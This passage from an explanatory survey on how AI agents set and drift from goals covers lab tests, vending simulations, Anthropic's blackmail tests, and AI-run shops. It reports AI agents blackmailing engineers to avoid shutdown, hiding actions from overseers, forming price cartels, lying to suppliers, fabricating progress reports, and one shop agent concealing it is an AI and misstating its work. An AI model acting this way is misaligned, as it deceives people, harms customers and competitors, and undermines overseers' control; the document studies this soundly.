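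Some apparent drift may be poor execution. After long runs in which the goal changed, several models put new money into profitable stocks but kept their old environmental ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions told the models to use the whole budget, but a model could still hold the profit goal and carry it out badly. Clarifying in the prompt that the budget included stocks already held helped GPT-5-mini in particular, which then followed the goal consistently.

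Menon and colleagues also tested the models in a simulated emergency room, with instructions to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Critically ill patients had a 20 per cent chance of dying in each round, and the models received messages urging them to treat the sickest first. Most newer models kept to the instructions. This earned them low drift scores even though they left critically ill, uninsured patients waiting, because the score measures obedience to the instructions and not whether the result is good.

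*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in longer conversations and that simple reminders of the goal reduced it. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two causes of drift that need different repairs. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from what the model later reads. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the model loses track of what the goal refers to. For example, a bakery's orchestrator would show commitment drift if it left the owner's instruction to supply the shelter out of its nightly notes, and binding drift if it kept the instruction but sent the shelter's bread to a café.

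*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) says there is still no standard criterion for deciding that an agent has drifted, and lists teleological coherence among several early proposals. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* claims that earlier models sometimes mistook a steering message for a new goal and lost sight of the original request, and that Astra can take in new requirements without making that mistake.

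### Agents that direct other agents

In the takeover experiment, one agent passed its drift to another without giving it an order, whereas an orchestrator passes on goals deliberately. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a planning step divides a goal into subgoals and a verification step checks whether the agent has met the goal before it reports that it is done. The work may still not follow the plan, and verification may find a problem only after the agent has wasted much effort.

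The paper therefore proposes a steering agent that watches other agents as they work and intervenes when they drift. The steering agent learns to detect and correct drift through reinforcement learning. Drift is harder to detect than errors or repeated actions, because each step towards the wrong goal can look reasonable by itself.

The steering agent chooses how to bring another agent back to its goal, but somebody else has already set that goal, so this is closer to level 3 than level 4 on the bakery scale. A test of level 4 would let an orchestrator choose the measures for the agents under it, and then compare those measures with the owner's purpose. In the earlier example of returned loaves, the experimenter could check whether the orchestrator chose a limit on returns or maximum output, and whether it asked about the shelter.

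### Simulated businesses

Running a business tests whether a model can pursue a goal through thousands of small decisions. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, gave language models a simulated vending machine to operate. Each task was simple, but performance often got worse over a long run. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes this pattern as high variance, not steady decline. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. The meltdowns had no clear connection with the model's memory filling up. They were failures to pursue the given goal, and they can be explained without assuming that the model had a competing one.

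Vending-Bench 2, from the AI company Andon Labs, lasts a simulated year. Each model starts with $500 and is scored on its final bank balance. The test adds complications such as dishonest suppliers, and the main score is the average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500. Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard in July 2026 with $11,182, according to TechFeed. That is still far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good strategy could earn.

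A final balance does not show how a model earned it. *AutoVend* (2026), which extends the idea to businesses with several sites, criticises reliance on final outcomes for this reason and also measures performance at each site. The most informative results from Vending-Bench come from the messages models write, especially in the Arena version, where several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

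An invented example shows why price agreements are attractive. Suppose three machines sell bottled water that costs $1 a bottle.

| Prices | Bottles sold by each machine | Profit for each machine |
|---|---|---|
| All charge $3 | 100 | $200 |
| All charge $1.50 after a price war | 120 | $60 |
| One charges $2.50, the others $3 | 200 for the cheaper machine, 50 for each of the others | $300 for the cheaper machine, $100 for each of the others |

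A model whose only goal is a higher balance has a reason to propose a minimum price of $3 and then undercut it, since both actions serve that goal.

Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors in the Arena into a price-fixing cartel. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought exclusively from them, and listed "refund avoidance" among its successes at the end of the year. Opus 4.8 earned less, but it joined price cartels less often than earlier Claude models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which found no sign of the earlier models' deceptive tactics.

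The improvement did not carry over to Claude Fable 5. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. In one run, it planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices, a small example of instrumental convergence.

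TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished a July 2026 Arena round with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200. The models knew that their competitors were AI systems but not which ones. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi.

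Opus 5 also recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but it later proposed minimum prices and a division of products among the competitors. Sarma expects this weakness, not treating a recognised legal limit as binding, in all optimisers. But GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in April 2026 with "clean tactics", according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as reported in Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). If he is right, a model could pursue a high balance successfully without cheating.

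The models' conduct served the goal in their instructions, which was to increase the balance. The cartels and the plan to control a competitor were subgoals that nobody had requested, but they are not evidence that any model had replaced its final goal.

### When an assigned goal conflicts with the company's plans

In the Arena, a model could pursue its goal without opposing the people who had given it the job. Anthropic's 2025 tests of "agentic misalignment" instead placed models in a fictional company whose plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal or threatened to replace the model. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from across the industry sometimes took seriously harmful actions, including blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. In one run that The Jerusalem Post describes, a model read emails suggesting that the company would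 shut it down, and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair.

The highest reported rate of blackmail in any situation was 96 per cent, for Claude Opus 4. In a separate test from the same period, Opus 4 normally used milder methods, such as appealing to managers. Notebookcheck reports that it resorted to blackmail only when evaluators had removed those alternatives.

When the model's assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans, the model may have used blackmail, unprompted, to protect that goal. Its final goal would then have stayed the same even though the company wanted it to change. The cases in which the model faced only replacement are harder to interpret. It might have tried to keep running in order to finish its work, or because training had given it a preference for continuing to exist. It might also have been imitating familiar stories about machines that resist being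 shut down. The rate of blackmail does not show which explanation is correct.

Anthropic later changed its training, and *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test. In one successful set of training examples, Claude had to advise a user who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking norms or undermining oversight. According to Claw Times, 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these examples worked as well as 85 million tokens of training data that closely resembled the test. Training on documents about Claude's intended character, together with stories about AI systems behaving well, reduced the misconduct by more than a factor of three.

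Training on different situations matters because a model can learn to pass one test without changing more generally. Claw Times notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the blackmail test but did less well outside it. A follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found other failures in newer models, including attempts to hide actions from their overseers. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models only days before reports of the model's conduct in the Arena. Both the description and the reports could be correct, because a year of competition creates temptations that may not arise in Anthropic's own tests.

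### Whether the prompt supplies the goal

A sceptic can object that experimenters wrote these goals, assigned the models' roles and arranged the temptations. A model told to maximise a bank balance will behave like a ruthless trader, and one that finds news of its shutdown and evidence of an affair in the same inbox may recognise the plot of a thriller. On this view, the experiments show how models act in scenarios written for them, but don't show whether they have goals of their own.

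The objection is right about final goals. Everitt et al. and Arike et al. tested only goals given in instructions, and both groups leave goals acquired in training for later research.

The objection is weaker for subgoals that nobody requested. The Arena gave every competitor the same aim, but some models proposed cartels much more often than others. Anthropic's training also eliminated blackmail in a test where earlier Claude models had often used it. Training must therefore affect how models pursue a goal, even when the prompt supplies that goal. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) also found that coding agents given rules to follow during long tasks broke some much more readily than others, partly depending on how well a rule fitted the values they had learned. Arike and colleagues likewise found that emails were most persuasive when they appealed to a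 model's training to be helpful, harmless or honest.

Researchers can estimate the prompt's influence by changing it. *From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models from nine developers in scenarios where the models could commit blackmail, espionage or murder. It used five versions of the instructions, ranging from safety-focused to permissive, and some told the model whether anyone was monitoring it. OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to have greatly reduced the harmful behaviour in their latest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

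These good results are less certain if models can tell when they are being tested. A remark in the discussion of that post describes the latest Claude and GPT models as extremely good at telling a test from real use, and Menon and colleagues also saw signs in some transcripts that a model knew it was being tested. Such a model might behave better than it would at work, or worse because it believes that nobody can be hurt.

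A practical reply to the sceptic is that businesses also give their AI systems goals and roles through prompts, so an owner who writes "maximise the balance" may get a cartel whether or not the model has its own goal of forming one. It remains unclear how far behaviour in a simulation carries over to a real business. For example, a simulated customer who is owed a refund cannot come back and argue, whereas customers could in Project Vend, in which Claude ran a real shop.

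## Trials in which AI agents ran real businesses

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a language model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in a trial called Project Vend. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs has since put AI agents in charge of more vending machines, a boutique with human staff and a café. The trials involved real customers and real losses, and accounts of them make it fairly clear which decisions the agents made and which ones people kept.

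### Project Vend's first phase

People set the final goal of running the shop at a profit. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic let it decide what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder or drop a product, and how to answer customers. The customers were Anthropic employees, who wrote to it on Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge at its request and also posed as the wholesaler. This arrangement is roughly level 3 on the bakery scale.

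Claudius lost money. A customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, and it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a time it told customers to send their payments to an account that did not exist.

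The discounts are better evidence about its goals. Claudius offered 25 per cent off to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. On an item bought for $8 and priced at $10, that discount turns a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests. If so, Claudius had a tendency that competed with its assigned goal, but neither Claudius nor anyone who wanted the shop to make a profit had chosen that tendency. Because the invented payment account helped nobody, it is easier to explain as an error.

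On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It went back to normal after deciding that the episode had been an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused it. Claudius had no other restocking service to turn to and went on running the same shop for the same purpose, so the threat is weak evidence of an attempt to escape supervision.

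### An AI chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and spread to New York and London. Claudius received customer-tracking software, a web browser, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius still could not pay suppliers itself, so a person had to be involved in every purchase.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash. People assigned the CEO its role and gave it a tool for setting objectives. It used the tool to set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back. This is close to level 4 work, because one AI system chose the measures that another worked towards, while people still decided what the shop was for.

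In one message, the CEO set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, required its own approval for all financial decisions, and banned prices with a margin under 50 per cent. The margin rule was sensible because a shop can meet a revenue target without making a profit, by selling at a loss. The CEO also gave revenue so far as $2,649.20 and the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too small.

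After the CEO arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of items given away halved. But the CEO approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, with more than 100 refusals. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

Refunds can cost a shop far more than discounts. Suppose a shop buys an item for $12 and sells it for $20. A 10 per cent discount leaves a profit of $6, but a full refund to a customer who keeps the item leaves a loss of $12. A fall in the number of discounts is therefore a poor measure of financial discipline if refunds replace them.

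Loss-making weeks largely disappeared in the second phase, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the CEO agent. The CEO and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses, as copied critics would in Drexler's scheme. They sometimes chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic gives more credit to a rule, imposed by people, that Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes became realistic. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, also did well, perhaps because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

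People had to step in several times. Claudius and the CEO were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and backed off when someone told it that it had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on the CEO's name, an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for this name, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected CEO. The overseers had to take back control and give the post to Seymour Cash, whom they had already chosen for it. The agents gave way to people each time, but Claudius was bad at recognizing which people had authority.

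### Customers who supplied new aims

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its agents, which ran on six language models, had served more than 500 people and sold over $14,000 of goods. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from its staff.

In one case, a customer asked an agent to include scores for "trust" and "business" in every message. The agent then launched a "happy hour" with everything at $1, and seemed to prioritize the scores over profit. It agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It sold another customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,345, against $40 of revenue. After somebody questioned the finances, it asked Andon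 Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

The customer had in effect given the agent a new proxy measure, although the owner's goal was still in its instructions. This can happen to a level 4 controller because it has the authority to change its measures and may accept suggestions from people with no right to make them. Reminding the agents of the profit goal often got them to pursue it again, as in the laboratory tests of drift.

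Another agent, without being asked, created its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman. The title gave the customer no legal power over the business, which Andon Labs still owned. This weakens the case that the agent was working at level 5, even though a board can normally decide what a company is for. The agent was also giving authority away, which is not what one would expect from the argument about instrumental convergence.

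Andon Labs looked for power-seeking and found only the ordinary kind that helps a business grow, such as efforts to enter new markets. No agent refused maintenance or a shutdown. In a group of three agents, one of which was the CEO, the other two never tried to get around the CEO's decisions in months of operation. This is mildly reassuring about those systems, but they were also poor at long-term planning, so they may have lacked the ability to resist as much as the inclination.

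Andon Labs and Anthropic later ran a vending machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

### Andon Market

In 2026, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district at $7,500 a month. It gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. SFist (2026) reports that the only conditions were that Luna spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit, and that the founders did not expect the shop to make much money. The shop, called Andon Market, opened in April.

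Luna decided what kind of shop to run, designed the brand, chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural, according to The Next Web's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). The shop sold candles, books, games and prints. Luna also hired staff. Andon Labs's launch announcement, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, says that Luna identified a need for staff and so advertised for them. Since a shop needs someone to unlock the door, hiring is a clear example of an unrequested subgoal that serves the assigned goal.

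Luna held about 20 interviews, most lasting five to 15 minutes, and hired two people at first. It did not always disclose that it was an AI unless an applicant asked. It reasoned that saying so in the advertisement would put off good candidates. The concealment was a means to hiring people, much as misleading a supplier was a means to a higher bank balance in the simulated vending businesses, though on a smaller scale.

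People kept some decisions and reversed others. Andon Labs obtained the permits, legally employs all the workers and guarantees their pay. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, adds that the company's team handles personnel matters, such as arranging pay when Luna cancels a shift. Luna scheduled too few staff for a busy weekend, then changed the rota after talking to the team. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) explains that a separate program compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs to violations. Staff can then intervene through Slack.

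In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, written 13 days into the trial, Luna says that it makes dozens of decisions a day and that most need no human input. Its examples include ordering tinned seafood and changing employees' schedules. It says that it turns to "the Board", its name for the people above it, when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. This fits the other accounts, but Luna is not a reliable source. The OECD entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) records that it made false statements about what it had done in the shop, though an AI system generated that summary too.

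Luna made frequent mistakes. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan. The day after opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Errors in the rota later closed the shop for several days, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article based on reporting by The New York Times. Two doctors who visited in June found Luna offline and the employee unable to take payment. They spent about two weeks buying two mugs by email, and the mugs arrived broken.

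Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders considered this unlikely at the time of the opening, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* cites a report in Time that the bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, a loss of $38,814. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, so either sales covered nearly all the other costs, including wages, or some costs came out of a different account. In September, a visitor from the news site SFGate found no customers.

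### The dismissal

Andon Labs announced in August 2026 that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The company believes this was the first time an AI boss had done so. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human* quotes the conversation logs, which make it possible to separate Luna's part from the part that people played:

1. Somebody asked Luna whether the shop had basic workplace rules, and Luna wrote a handbook. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness to shorter hours or dismissal.
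2. One employee began to arrive late almost every day, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday. Luna had lost track of the handbook and excused each incident.
3. Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a verbal warning. It said that dismissal would be premature because there was no earlier formal step on file.
4. Andon Labs told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place. Luna then recommended dismissal.
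5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

In The Next Web's version of the second step, Luna instead spent months issuing warnings and arranging extra training. Luna's remark that no formal step was on file makes Mint's version more likely, unless the warnings were informal.

Luna had written the standard, but people decided when to apply it, supplied the fact that changed the outcome and had the final say. Andon Labs acknowledges that Luna "needed a nudge" (Pirate Wires, 2026). Co-founder Lukas Petersson said the company would have intervened if the decision had been illegal or unethical, but that this one was justified and a human boss would have acted much sooner. The review was a safeguard, but not an independent one, because the reviewers had raised the matter themselves and probably already had an opinion about it.

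Luna was lenient before the dismissal and has been since. In July, when it was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded this as "no issue". Fable 5 also started price cartels in Andon Labs's simulated businesses. The same model can evidently be ruthless in one setting and indulgent in another, which makes it hard to predict from a simulation alone how an AI manager will treat people.

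Luna also had less authority over its staff than its job title suggests. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the same employee asked to buy snacks with the company card, and did so even after Luna withdrew its permission. A colleague told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had and described his boss as "a damn near non-entity". Other workers called the experience "nauseating and disgusting", according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Workers can dislike having an AI system set the rules even if it rarely enforces them.

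### A café in Stockholm and a company of agents

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm. People again chose the type of business, and a lead agent called Mona ran it. When the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers by itself, according to Fortune (2026).

Mona's mistakes mostly concerned the physical world. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the sandwiches. Tinned tomatoes keep longer, but Mona had tried to reduce waste without considering what makes a good sandwich, a mistake similar to the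 bakery controller's when it dropped the sourdough. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", an informal kind of human review that happened only after the money had been spent.

In 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a start-up whose executives and employees were AI agents, and reported on it in *Wired* and in his podcast *Shell Game*. Ratliff decided that the company should develop a product, and the agents discussed ideas and helped to make Sloth Surf, an application that wastes time on the internet on a user's behalf. The agents also reported progress that had not happened, such as user tests that nobody had carried out. These false reports went into the agents' stored memories, so the agents later relied on them as facts.

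HurumoAI's agents often did nothing until somebody prompted them, and then continued for too long. After Ratliff casually mentioned a staff outing, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning one and used up the credit that paid for running them. They had adopted a subgoal that he never intended to give them and that did not serve the company. But there is no sign that the agents valued outings for their own sake, and a simpler explanation is that each message prompted another reply.

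### Who set which goals

| Decision | Project Vend, first phase | Project Vend, second phase | Andon Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final goal | People: a profitable shop | People: the same | People: open a shop and make a profit |
| Targets for others | Few, as Claudius worked alone | The AI CEO, for Claudius | Luna, for its staff |
| Measures | People judged the shop by its finances | People judged profit, and the CEO counted revenue, margins and loss-making sales | People judged profit, and Luna wrote the attendance rules |
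| Daily tasks | Claudius | Claudius, following procedures that people required | Luna |
| Power to overrule | Anthropic and Andon Labs | The same, with the CEO above Claudius | Andon Labs |

Both Luna and the AI CEO set goals for others, which supports the argument that running a workflow involves choosing subgoals. Luna set goals for humans, with at least one serious consequence. Neither replaced the profit goal, and people could have stopped either at any time.

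One passage in Luna's own account might suggest otherwise. Luna wrote that the real question is whether an AI can build something that matters to a neighbourhood, and that the shop will have failed if people come only because an AI runs it. Andon Labs had asked for a profit, not a contribution to the neighbourhood. Taken literally, the passage means that Luna had given the shop a new purpose. But Luna was replying in public to sceptical comments on Hacker News, a technology forum, and a shopkeeper who wants customers has good commercial reasons to talk about the community. A choice in which the two aims conflict would be better evidence. For example, the statement would deserve more weight if Luna kept an unprofitable book club running after its owners had reminded it about profit.

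The Next Web says that every important decision so far has followed a human prompt. That is true of the handbook and the dismissal, but less so of the hiring and the choice of stock, where the only prompt was the original instruction to open a shop. A human manager who hired staff after that instruction would get credit for initiative. Luna was much worse at noticing that a decision was due after months of small changes. This matters for workflow control because a manager has to know when a measure needs attention as well as how to choose one.

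### Limits of the trials

Andon Labs was involved in nearly all these businesses, and most used models from Anthropic, its partner in Project Vend. Both companies benefit from public attention. Barmann sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except to market the company behind it. In September 2026, Slashdot reported that Andon Labs was opening up its platform, which gives it a commercial reason to interest people in AI-run businesses. The companies have published many embarrassing failures, not just successes, but funny failures attract far more readers than routine days with correct orders and punctual staff.

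Andon Labs reminded the agents of their goals, handled refunds and stopped bad emails, including one to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing algorithms for a vending business, so the results look better than the agents could have managed alone. But employees at the AI companies also tried to trick the agents several times a day, which made the results look worse than they would have with ordinary customers. It is not known how far these two effects cancel out.

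Project Vend also had no comparison group. In its second phase, Anthropic added a CEO but also changed the model, the tools and the instructions, and Anthropic's employees grew tired of demanding discounts. Any of these could have reduced the discounts. A fairer test would run several similar shops, randomly assign an AI CEO to some of them, and compare their profits. Andon Market likewise has no comparable shop with a human manager. New boutiques often lose money in their first months, and a person with the same rent and location might have lost as much as Luna did.

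Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with seven leading models and said that most would have made the same decision. This is some evidence that the recommendation was not peculiar to one model. But the replay tested what models recommend once somebody has raised the question, and Luna's main failure was that it never raised it itself.

### What the trials imply for narrow AI

Each of these agents was a general system given a narrow job. Luna needed its broad abilities to choose a concept, interview applicants and write a handbook, so the trials do not show that a system competent only in retail could do the same.

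The agents' broad abilities also caused some of the trouble. A program that only sets prices would never claim to own a blue blazer or discuss transcendence with its manager, and customers could not flatter it into a discount. But it would have failed in other ways, because somebody would have had to tell it about the onion law and the missing stove, and it could not have noticed that they mattered.

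Attendance shows how work might be divided between a simple program and a person or more capable system. The employee at Andon Market was on time for only six of 23 shifts, so the third late arrival must have come by the ninth shift. A very simple program that compared clock-in times with the rota would have caught it, and would not have lost track of the rule. But the handbook counted only unexcused lateness, and Luna kept accepting excuses. A person or a much more capable system would have had to decide which excuses were good enough. If the owner let the program count every late arrival instead, it would enforce attendance more strictly than Luna did, without understanding anything about the employees.

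## Deployed systems that assign work, score it or pass on goals

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (OECD, 2025) uses the term "algorithmic management" for software, with or without AI, that fully or partly automates tasks traditionally done by human managers. A program that compared clock-in times with the rota and flagged late arrivals would be a small example. Large employers have used such software for years. Most of it is much narrower than the language models that ran Andon Labs's shops, so it is better evidence of what a narrow system can do with control over people's work.

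### A warehouse and a delivery platform

Workers in Amazon's warehouses carry scanners that record each item they handle. Software tells them which item to fetch or store next, and calculates how fast they work and how long they pause. In a letter that The Verge published in 2019, an Amazon lawyer wrote that the system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. The letter concerned a warehouse in Baltimore that had dismissed roughly 300 people for low productivity in about a year. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system.

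CNIL, the French data protection authority, described three of the measures when it fined Amazon's French warehouse business in December 2023. One flagged workers who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one, since haste can cause mistakes. Another recorded pauses of ten minutes or more, and the third recorded pauses of between one and ten minutes. CNIL considered the measures excessive because workers might have to justify even a short interruption. Amazon disputed CNIL's conclusions. The software timed the workers, but people had decided that 1.25 seconds was too fast and that short pauses were worth recording.

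Deliveroo's riders in Italy used to book their shifts on a calendar that opened at three different times on Mondays. Riders with the best records could book first and had the best choice of hours. Software calculated these records from how often riders missed booked shifts or cancelled them late, and how often they worked on busy weekend evenings. In December 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that this discriminated against riders who went on strike, because the software treated a strike or an illness like any other absence. Deliveroo could have programmed exceptions for these absences, as it already did for riders injured on an earlier shift and for faults in its own platform.

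| Decision | Amazon's warehouses | Deliveroo in Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Next task | Software assigns items | Software offers orders |
| What counts as good work | People chose measures of speed, errors and pauses | People chose measures of attendance and weekend work |
| Each worker's score | Software | Software |
| Result of a low score | Software could generate a warning or dismissal, which supervisors could override | Software opened the calendar later |
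| Purpose of the business | People | People |

Both systems do level 3 work on the bakery scale. They are very narrow, and they affected people's income without needing to understand why somebody was late. This partly answers the sceptic's doubt about narrow AI and management. A narrow system can direct a large workforce if people have already reduced good work to a few quantities, though it will miss whatever those quantities leave out.

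### The OECD's survey of managers

The OECD asked managers how common such software is in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, from the body that represents trade unions at the OECD, gives the sample as more than 6,000 mid-level managers. The OECD asked about 15 uses:

| Type of tool | Uses |
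|---|---|
| Instruction | Allocating schedules and activities, assigning clients to workers, giving task instructions |
| Monitoring | Tracking completed work, hours, speed, location, fatigue or alertness, health and safety, and the content or tone of conversations |
| Evaluation | Setting workers' targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance, keeping a leaderboard |

New Stardom's *How Algorithms Are Quietly Taking Charge of Everyday Work* reports that 90 per cent of the American companies surveyed, 79 per cent of the European ones and about 40 per cent of the Japanese ones used algorithmic management. A company counts as a user if it has even one such tool, so the figures include firms that only schedule shifts with software. They do not show how many firms let software run a whole workflow.

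Setting targets, the use closest to level 4, belongs to the least widespread group of tools, those that evaluate workers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* found that evaluation tools were very common only in the United States. This suggests that employers elsewhere are more willing to let software assign and monitor work than evaluate it.

In the OECD working paper, Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu report that managers mostly thought the tools improved their decisions. But the managers also reported that it was unclear who was accountable, that they could not easily follow the tools' logic, and that the tools did not protect workers' health well enough. The difficulty in following the logic matters most for control, because a manager who cannot follow the reasoning behind a recommendation can still reject it but has little basis for deciding when to.

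Surveys of managers leave out the people whose work the software directs, but workers don't always know whether software is managing them. In a union survey described in UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management*, 34 per cent of respondents, mostly in European technology and telecommunications firms, did not know whether their workplace used such tools. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, based on a survey of all 27 EU countries in 2024 and 2025, found that a third of workers used AI for their jobs. That is weak evidence of how software manages them, because someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails may still get their shifts from a human manager.

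### How scores change the work

Field studies show that measuring work changes it, but the direction depends on what is measured. Aruna Ranganathan and Alan Benson's *A Numbers Game* (2020) examines an Indian garment factory that began to count each worker's output in real time. It reports that workers on simple tasks became more productive, partly because they turned the count into a game against themselves, while workers on complex tasks became less productive. The number of finished pieces was a fairly good measure of simple sewing but missed much of what made complex work good, and the workers doing that work found the count discouraging.

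A much larger test began in December 2017, when an American rule required most long-distance lorry drivers to record their hours with an electronic device instead of on paper logs, which were easy to falsify. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found that drivers obeyed the legal limits on hours more often, but accidents did not fall. Drivers for small firms also committed more unsafe driving offences, such as speeding. The regulator wanted safer roads but measured hours at the wheel. Drivers who could no longer falsify their hours had more reason to save time by driving faster.

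Software can also improve how people feel about their work. Bai, Dai and colleagues ran a 15-day experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba, in which half the workers got their picking lists from a machine and half from a person. The same rule assigned the lists in both groups. Workers nevertheless considered the machine fairer, and those who used it picked items about 16 to 18 per cent more efficiently. The experiment was short, and the machine only handed out tasks, without scoring anyone or threatening their jobs, so the result is weak evidence about a system like the one in Baltimore.

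The evidence on injuries is more disputed. A US Senate committee reported in December 2024 that Amazon's researchers had linked faster work to more injuries, and that the company had declined to adopt changes they recommended. Amazon replied that a later internal review had found the analysis wrong. If the link is real, a system that tracks only items per hour will score a faster pace as an improvement, even if it injures people, until the injured workers miss work.

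### Whether an adjusted target is a goal that software has set

In 2024, California's labour commissioner fined Amazon about $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon contested the fine, arguing that it had no fixed quotas because it compared workers with their peers. The commissioner replied that the law was meant to cover exactly this kind of system. The dispute is about disclosure, but it also raises the question of who sets an unwritten target.

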